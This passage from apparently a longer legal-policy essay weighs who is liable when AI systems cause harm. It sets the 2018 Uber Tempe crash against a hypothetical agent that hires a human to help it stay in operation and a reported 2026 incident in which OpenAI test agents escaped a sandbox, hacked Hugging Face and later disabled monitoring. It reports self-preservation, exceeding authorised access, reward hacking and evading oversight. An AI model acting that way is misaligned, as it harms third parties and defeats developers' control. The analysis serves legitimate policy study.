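An intelligence investigation could also make it harder to correct the model. The agent's explanations of itself in its messages to Ruben might help the developer's engineers work out how it developed the goal of staying in operation. But FISA applications and the material they produce are usually classified, and most engineers have no security clearance. Wiegmann and colleagues told the Senate that officials sometimes couldn't show classified information even to a grand jury. A court might temporarily seal messages collected with an ordinary warrant, but nobody would need a clearance to read them.

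## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: charging the person nearest to a faulty machine

A fatal crash in Arizona is a better test than an invented case like Ruben's of whether pursuing a person delays the repair of a machine, because official records date nearly every step. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined why the car had not stopped.

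### The last six seconds

Uber had added its own driving system to an ordinary Volvo, using radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The system drove by itself on mapped test routes, and Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

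| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
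| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movements partly from its previous positions. It discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's engineers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians, although the company trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers.

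The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the car did not alert the driver. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within set limits, including a maximum deceleration of about 0.7 g. It would not brake hard merely to reduce the speed of impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

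Volvo sells the model with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set this to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, tested the car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

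Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB gave the "probable cause" as Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed as contributing factors the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

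### One defendant

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had worked with Uber before. Because of that conflict of interest, they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) wrote on 4 March that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", without giving reasons. Her decision ended the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

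Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses and left the offence "undesignated", meaning the court could later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour.

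Prosecutors could prove either charge without showing that anybody else had committed a crime. In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence, and endangerment means recklessly putting another person at substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The prosecutors therefore did not have to address whether a machine can commit an offence for a human to assist, which is the question that makes Ruben hard to convict.

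That route would not work against Ruben, though. Nobody employed him to supervise the agent, and the law generally doesn't punish people for carelessly making a theft easier. An employee who was supposed to monitor the agent for its developer, but watched television while it escaped, would be a closer match for Vasquez. Even that employee could face these charges only if the escape killed somebody or put somebody in physical danger.

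### Elish's moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like Vasquez's a *moral crumple zone*. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and ran it. Elish first posted the paper in April 2016, almost two years before Herzberg died, so she did not base the idea on this crash.

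One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and the reactor's cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in an important tank, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times front page blamed "human error". Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that the coverage paid too little attention to the people who designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a blocked pipe.

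Vasquez had more control than those operators, and prosecutors were right that she was careless. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and she knew Uber prohibited drivers from using phones.

But Uber had much more control over how likely such carelessness was. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the others, so it knew the problem went beyond one driver.

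*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's seat to respond instantly. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds suggests that she did not need to be that quick. A harder question is whether people can stay alert for hours while a machine drives competently. The NTSB concluded from research in aviation, industry and other fields that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, and less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, thought Uber had become complacent too, and wrote in a separate statement that the company had dropped the second person because everything was going so well.

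Elish's idea therefore fits the outcome of the criminal case better than it fits Vasquez's own conduct. It was fair to blame Vasquez for watching her phone, but she was the only person prosecuted for a crash that several people's decisions had made more likely. Polk may have had a good legal reason for clearing Uber, such as the difficulty of proving a company's state of mind, but she did not state one.

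### Did the prosecution delay the repairs?

Elish's paper is mainly about who takes the blame. The diversion claim goes a step further, because it says that blaming a person leaves the machine unrepaired. The dates in Tempe count against it:

| Date | Criminal case | Car and safety rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 March 2018 | Police are investigating | Uber stops testing on all public roads |
| July 2018 | | Pennsylvania publishes new guidance on testing |
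| September 2018 | | Uber has software that avoids the crash in a simulation |
| 20 December 2018 | | Uber resumes testing in Pittsburgh with a changed system |
| 4 March 2019 | Polk clears Uber | |
| 19 November 2019 | | The NTSB adopts its report |
| 15 September 2020 | Prosecutors charge Vasquez | |
| 28 July 2023 | Vasquez pleads guilty and is sentenced | |

Uber had made its main changes nearly 21 months before prosecutors charged Vasquez. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

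Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department, which it had lacked before. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran that simulation itself, and when testing resumed it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. But the engineers had clearly dealt with the faults that the NTSB later described.

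The charge against Vasquez can't have caused, slowed or replaced changes that Uber had already made. By the time she pleaded guilty, Uber had sold its self-driving division.

The police investigation is harder to rule out as an influence on Uber, since it began on the night of the crash and the company could have faced charges until March 2019. The threat of charges might have encouraged Uber to fix the car, or it might have made the company more secretive. The record shows little sign of secrecy, since Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data from the car.

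In November 2019, the NTSB found that Arizona had still not changed its requirements, so other companies could test there exactly as Uber had. Blaming the driver might also have taken pressure off the state, but nobody had charged Vasquez by then, and Arizona's inaction probably had more to do with its general policy of light regulation, which it had adopted by 2015. By contrast, officials in Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, said that the crash had significantly influenced their July 2018 guidance, which asks companies that test above 25 mph to put a second person in the car or give a single driver enhanced training.

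Tempe police helped the safety investigation by obtaining the streaming records that showed what Vasquez's phone was doing. The NTSB relied on these records. Police also tested the car's brakes and checked how far away a driver could see a pedestrian at night, with NTSB investigators present.

The prospect of prosecution may also have discouraged Vasquez from giving an accurate account. She told the NTSB that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The records contradicted her on both points. She may have feared prosecution or losing her job, or she may have misremembered. The recordings made her account less important, but investigators of a runaway agent may have no such recordings and might depend on what its helper is willing to tell them.

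### A fault and a goal

Vasquez neglected her duty to stop the car and had nothing to gain from where it went, whereas Ruben knowingly helped an agent for a cut. Her case therefore shows what happens when prosecutors pursue the nearest person, but not how well prosecution works against someone who knowingly helps a machine.

The difference between the machines matters more for the diversion claim. Uber's car had a fault but no goal of its own, so it would not have exploited Vasquez's inattention or sought out a less attentive driver. Engineers could trace the crash to particular design decisions, change them and replay the same six seconds. An AI agent's goal of staying in operation comes from its training, and there may be no single design decision to reverse. If a retrained agent doesn't write to Ruben in a replay, it might still get its servers some other way. Uber also took its whole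 fleet off the road within a day, which a developer can't do with copies that have escaped. Repairing a misaligned model would probably take longer and need more sustained attention, so diverting effort from the repair could do more damage than it could have done at Uber.

The legal separation between the two investigations also protected the search for causes. Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable causes of accidents. Under its regulations, its investigations are not meant to determine anyone's liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Although the NTSB listed Vasquez first among the causes, it addressed none of its six recommendations to her. Two went to Arizona, two to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber.

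The NTSB (2019) asked the regulator to respond to its recommendations within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) did so on 6 March, but the recommendations were not binding.

A criminal court has a narrower job. Once Vasquez had pleaded guilty, the judge had no need to ask why the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been. The diversion claim is strongest where one body both assigns blame and looks for causes, because finding a culprit can end the inquiry, and weaker where a separate investigator has a duty to find the causes. If only the police investigated Ruben's agent, they could close the case when he was convicted, before anyone outside the company had asked why the agent left. The company's own inquiry could also stop at Ruben, and the company would have a motive to let it, since a story about a criminal freelancer is less embarrassing than one about its training methods.

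Uber made most of its changes before the NTSB had finished its report, so an outside investigator is not always necessary. But Uber had strong reasons to act, because it had stopped testing everywhere, Arizona's governor had suspended its permission to test in the state, and it needed to show that its cars were safe before they could return to the road. A developer that can keep selling its model while the police deal with Ruben would be under much less pressure.

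## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: what was done when there was no human helper

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody has publicly identified a person who helped the agents or told them to do it. The case gives some idea of where officials and a developer put their effort when there is no helper to treat as a misuser.

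### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a *sandbox*, a test environment that should have had no connection to anyone else's computers. According to a lawsuit described in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that normally stop high-risk hacking. The agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems.

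Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July, and the agents were active inside the company for about two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests. METR investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of those agents attacked Hugging Face.

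The investigators differ a little on the motive. Hugging Face's team believes the agents guessed that the site might hold the test's reference solutions and went looking for them instead of solving the problems. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. If Hugging Face's team is right, keeping the answers off the internet would remove the motive, but if METR is right, agents might still go after anything that reveals how the scorer works.

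By both accounts, the agents were trying to do well in a test that OpenAI had set. They had not developed a wish to stay in operation, as the agent that hired Ruben had. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that OpenAI attributes the break-in to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". That description is fair, because OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the problems, not to get hold of the answers or the scoring method.

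### The official response

With no helper to pursue, officials went after OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its AI was responsible |
| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry |
| 29 September | A non-profit sues OpenAI in California |
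| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" |
| 1 October | Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announce a bill on liability for AI agents |
| October | California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the incident, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

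*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the states asked for records including any notes an agent left for "future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. Engineers would want the same notes to work out what the agents were trying to do, so the legal demand for evidence also helps them fix the problem. A company that has received such a letter takes a serious legal risk if it deletes anything, whereas a frightened freelancer might wipe his phone before anyone asks for evidence.

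Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, demanded OpenAI's internal communications by 1 October and, in his letter, asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" He complained that OpenAI had left details out of its technical report and given the outside investigators too little information, as Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

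### Why nobody has been charged

No criminal charge over the break-in appears to be public as of mid-November 2026, although a grand jury can work in secret for months. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that a human who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The offences in the Act that best fit the break-in apply to somebody who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. One of them covers a person who does this and "recklessly causes damage". *AI Gone Rogue*, by the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests that this offence might reach a company that had deliberately switched off safeguards. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecution would still have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI's staff seem to have intended only that the agents attack targets inside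 the sandbox.

A company has no mind of its own, so American federal courts hold it liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. An AI agent is not an employee, and no employee is known to have committed this crime. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. Courts have been much less willing to combine innocent states of mind into a guilty intention that no single person had.

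A prosecutor might argue instead that OpenAI's managers deliberately avoided learning what would happen. Courts can treat that as knowledge, as they can with a hired worker who asks no questions. But under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case that criminal courts also follow, the managers must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Missing a sign is carelessness, which does not meet that standard. A manager who knew that agents in one test had attacked outsiders, and ran the same test again unchanged, would be at much greater legal risk. Independent researchers have tied OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software registry, but that does not establish what any manager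 knew in July.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that agents' actions are hard to prosecute under current law when no human intended the hacking. The Hugging Face case seems to fit that description, because the unauthorised access plainly happened but nobody with a guilty mind has been identified. Ruben's case is nearly the opposite, since he may have had a guilty mind but it is unclear whether anybody committed a crime for him to assist.

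### California's two civil cases

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI under two broad civil laws, and neither of the state's arguments requires proof that someone at OpenAI wanted the agents to hack anybody. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

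The case covers much more than Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents, which matters for the reporting duties that some laws now impose.

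The fines might be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants (OpenAI's foundation and its business arm) would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be far larger if a court counted differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and a court to order changes to them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court order is the remedy most likely to affect the agents.

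Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to a maker of opioid painkillers. OpenAI could argue that the doctrine doesn't fit Bonta's case, because the lead paint was already on the walls, whereas much of the danger from agents lies in what they might do next.

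The two sides also disagree about what to call the incident. Bonta said that talk of rogue AI had "evoked science fiction fantasies", and that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Melanie Mitchell has similarly complained that such language hides human decisions. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the problem "misaligned model activity" and said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab has identified. He is probably right that other labs have the problem too, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside companies, but OpenAI could still be at fault for this incident because it ran the test.

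Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit in New York, filed the earlier lawsuit. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and is asking a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. It is not seeking damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

The non-profit relies partly on AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026. In civil suits over harm caused by AI, the law bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Without that rule, OpenAI might have argued that the attack on Hugging Face was not its act because the agents decided on it themselves.

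AB 316 removes one defence, but the plaintiff must still prove its case. California's anti-hacking law mostly punishes people who act "knowingly", so the non-profit may still have to show that OpenAI knew about the access, or persuade the court to treat the agents' conduct as the company's own. AB 316 also lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

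That last exception matters when a person has helped the agent. Suppose the payroll company sued the developer of Ruben's agent in California. The developer could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but it could argue that Ruben had supplied the servers and that nobody could have foreseen this. Calling Ruben a misuser would help it make that argument. A court might still reject it, because a developer that knows agents look for human help would struggle to call his involvement unforeseeable. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI has no human helper to blame, so a plaintiff can more easily focus on the company.

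### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot" and announced a series of changes. Most of them limit what agents can do and leave their aims as they were:

| Measure | Effect | Does it change what the agents aim at? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More isolated sandboxes and less internet access | An agent has more difficulty getting out | No |
| Tighter control over model weights | Copying or stealing a model becomes harder | No |
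| More monitoring and quicker intervention | Staff notice and stop bad behaviour sooner | No |
| A framework for identifying agents that act against instructions | OpenAI learns which behaviour needs correcting | Only if engineers use the findings in training |
| A pause in training its most capable models | Those models stop learning new habits for a while | No, though it gives engineers time |

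The pause followed an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had introduced what it called security hardening. California alleges that an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI later said it would not resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards. If the allegation is right, the monitoring worked but the procedure for acting on an alarm failed. The agents also still tended to look for a way out of the more isolated sandboxes.

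Monitoring might also become less reliable. METR's catalogue of 44 earlier incidents contained no case of an agent effectively disabling its monitors. But in early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

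Changing the aim itself would mean changing what training rewards. If a model earns the same reward for a high score whether it solved the problem or found the answer somewhere, training gives it no reason to prefer solving the problem. Engineers could penalise unauthorised access and reward a model for admitting that it can't do a task. But they can only penalise what they detect, so a model might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to stop breaking in. An OpenAI spokesman told Kapko that the company was strengthening its "alignment practices" as well as its security. Some of that work may deal with training, though the public descriptions of the changes are mostly about containment.

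This case is some evidence against the claim that a human helper diverts effort from correcting an AI system. No human helped the agents, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure, but it still announced mostly containment measures. One explanation is that containment is quicker and easier to describe in a press statement than a change in training. This is only one case, and OpenAI may be doing more than it has announced, but it suggests that a developer might neglect to correct a model's goals even when there is no human helper to blame.

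### Making companies liable for their agents

Hawley and Murphy's bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would deal directly with the missing guilty mind. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to two groups, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

- *Operators* would be liable if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
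- *Developers* would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was capable of it.

Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them. The senators announced the bill in a news release from Hawley on 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, but it is not clear whether they have formally introduced it. It had not passed by November.

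The developer offence would fit the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was testing that ability. A prosecutor would have to prove only that its safeguards were unreasonable, not that anyone intended the break-in. OpenAI could answer that it had used a sandbox and had good reason to think it secure. A jury would have to decide how secure a sandbox ought to be, and what was reasonable in July 2026 may look careless a year later. A change in the law could not apply to the July break-in, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

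The operator offence is harder to interpret. In MeriTalk's summary, it is the agent that acts recklessly. Recklessness means ignoring a risk one is aware of, so a court would have to decide whether software can do that. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley himself describes users who deploy an agent "in a reckless way". That version would be much easier to apply, because prosecutors could look at what the user knew. Neither version clearly covers Ruben, who rents machines for an agent but doesn't run it. Under the bill, the payroll company's best target would be the developer, if its poor safeguards had let the agent out.

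Britain already has offences like this. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. The Bribery Act 2010 has a similar rule for bribery. Both apply only if a person, such as an employee or contractor, committed the underlying offence or did what would amount to it, so a company whose AI agent broke the law on its own would probably fall outside them. The American bill avoids this by treating the lack of safeguards as the company's own wrong.

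Hawley compares agents to any other product and predicts that companies would pay more attention to how they develop and train their models if they were liable for what the agents do. This is plausible, and liability, unlike a prosecution of Ruben, would put pressure on the people who can retrain the model. But a company can meet a duty to take reasonable safeguards by building better sandboxes, so the bill might encourage more of the containment that OpenAI has already chosen.

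Criminal liability could also make companies less candid. OpenAI told California about more than 80 incidents, but a lawyer for a company facing criminal charges might tell it to volunteer nothing. Painter asked the senators for more public disclosure about incidents, which would be hard to get if prosecutors built criminal cases on what companies disclose. Congress could reduce this conflict by protecting companies that report promptly, though that would also protect some careless ones.

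Contracts may shift part of the cost in the meantime. Dickinson Wright notes that one big AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can settle whether the provider or its customer pays, but it cannot bind a third party like Hugging Face and would not protect the provider from a criminal charge.

A bill in the House of Representatives would give the federal government clear authority to shut down rogue AI models, with the secretary of homeland security in the main role, according to Rep. Lieu's office. The government could act against the system without proving anyone's state of mind. This might have shortened the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI still ran the machines. It would do less against Ruben's agent, whose developer no longer controls the computers it runs on, unless the government could also order cloud providers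 to turn off their customers' machines.

### Agents that obey the law

All of these proposals place the duty on a person, a company or an official. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for building it into the agent. The paper proposes designing AI agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. Such an agent would be loyal to its user but would refuse to do anything illegal for them.

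They mainly worry about what they call "AI henchmen", agents that obey their user and break the law whenever it helps. A human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent can't go to prison, so a government that replaced its staff with obedient agents would lose that check. A criminal with a thousand such agents would also not need to recruit anybody.

O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents. They think current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so legal rules no longer have to be turned into computer code. Earlier scholars imagined doing that, but it works for a speed limit and not for a word like "reasonable". Agents would not need rights or full legal personality to have these duties. The law can forbid an agent to steal, for example, without letting it own anything. Developers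 would then train and test agents against those duties, and governments could require evidence that an agent follows the law before using it for important work.

The main objection is that the law could simply hold humans liable for what their agents do, much as it holds employers liable for their employees. O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that such liability is useful but incomplete. The person responsible may be impossible to identify, unable to pay, or protected by an official immunity. Liability is also usually imposed after the harm, while an agent that refuses prevents it. The Hugging Face case supports the reply in one respect, since months of letters, hearings and lawsuits have not settled who is liable.

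It is also unclear what it means for software to break a law that requires intent. This matters less for designing an agent than for convicting one. An engineer can ask whether an act would be a crime if a human did it knowingly and, if so, train the agent to refuse it, without a court having to decide whether the agent has a mind.

In the Hugging Face case, law-following would address the agent's own behaviour, which the containment measures miss. An agent that reliably followed the law would have recognised that the servers belonged to somebody else and stopped, even with an open route to them, though it might still have wanted a high score. Because law-following limits how an agent pursues its goal without changing the goal, it could be useful even if engineers never found out why the agent had the wrong one. Ruben's agent, for example, might have gone on wanting to stay in operation without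 robbing anyone to pay for it.

Training an agent to follow the law is itself an alignment problem. A model that learned to cheat for a score might learn to obey the law only when it thinks somebody is watching. In the British government's hacking exercises, it was unclear how far the agent believed that the people it deceived were real, and an agent that mistakes a real company for part of a test would see no law to break. Tests of hacking ability are especially hard because breaking in is the assignment, and the agent has to know exactly which computers it may attack. A law that required law-following agents would therefore need a way to check how they behave when they believe nobody is checking. A developer would need the same kind of check to show that it had corrected a misaligned model.

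## Incident-reporting laws and company safety policies: which category a mixed case falls in, and what follows

If the developer of Ruben's agent learns what happened, it has to work out whether it must tell anyone. That depends on reporting rules and safety policies, which have their own categories and mostly don't use the words "misuse" and "misalignment".

### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required companies that train the most powerful models to report every *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds. Suppose that nobody is hurt in Ruben's case and the payroll company loses a few million dollars:

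| Kind of incident | Does Ruben's case fit? |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying of them, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No. The agent copied its weights, but nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised | Almost certainly not. The damage is far too small |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No, for lack of an injury |
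| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the agent deceived the company on its way out |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Ruben's agent did the last two, but to meet the definition it would also have had to steal more than $1 billion.

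The Act covers conduct that would be theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human", so nobody has to decide whether software can commit a crime, which is the question that makes Ruben so hard to prosecute. Ruben's own part makes little difference, because the model only has to contribute materially to the harm, and a human can contribute too. A committed supporter who chose the agent's targets might count as human oversight, but the agent would still be evading its developer's control.

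Only the deception category requires no injury or damage. But the agent must deceive the developer, so fooling a cloud provider or a hired worker would not count. An agent that simply found an unguarded way out would not qualify either.

The developer could therefore probably keep quiet about Ruben's case without breaking SB 53. California officials took a similar view of the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and none of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote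 SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

Even a report required by law would contain little about the model. It has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to explain the cause or propose a correction. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to file, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A victim may know about the incident before the developer does. KQED reports that Hugging Face shut down an intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Members of the public can also file reports, so the payroll company or Ruben could file one.

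OpenAI has asked California to require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack fits that definition almost exactly. The requirement would be less useful against Ruben's agent, which was neither in training nor under evaluation by the time of the theft. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of covered models and developers, starting by January 2027, but the review doesn't include its definition of an incident.

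### The European code

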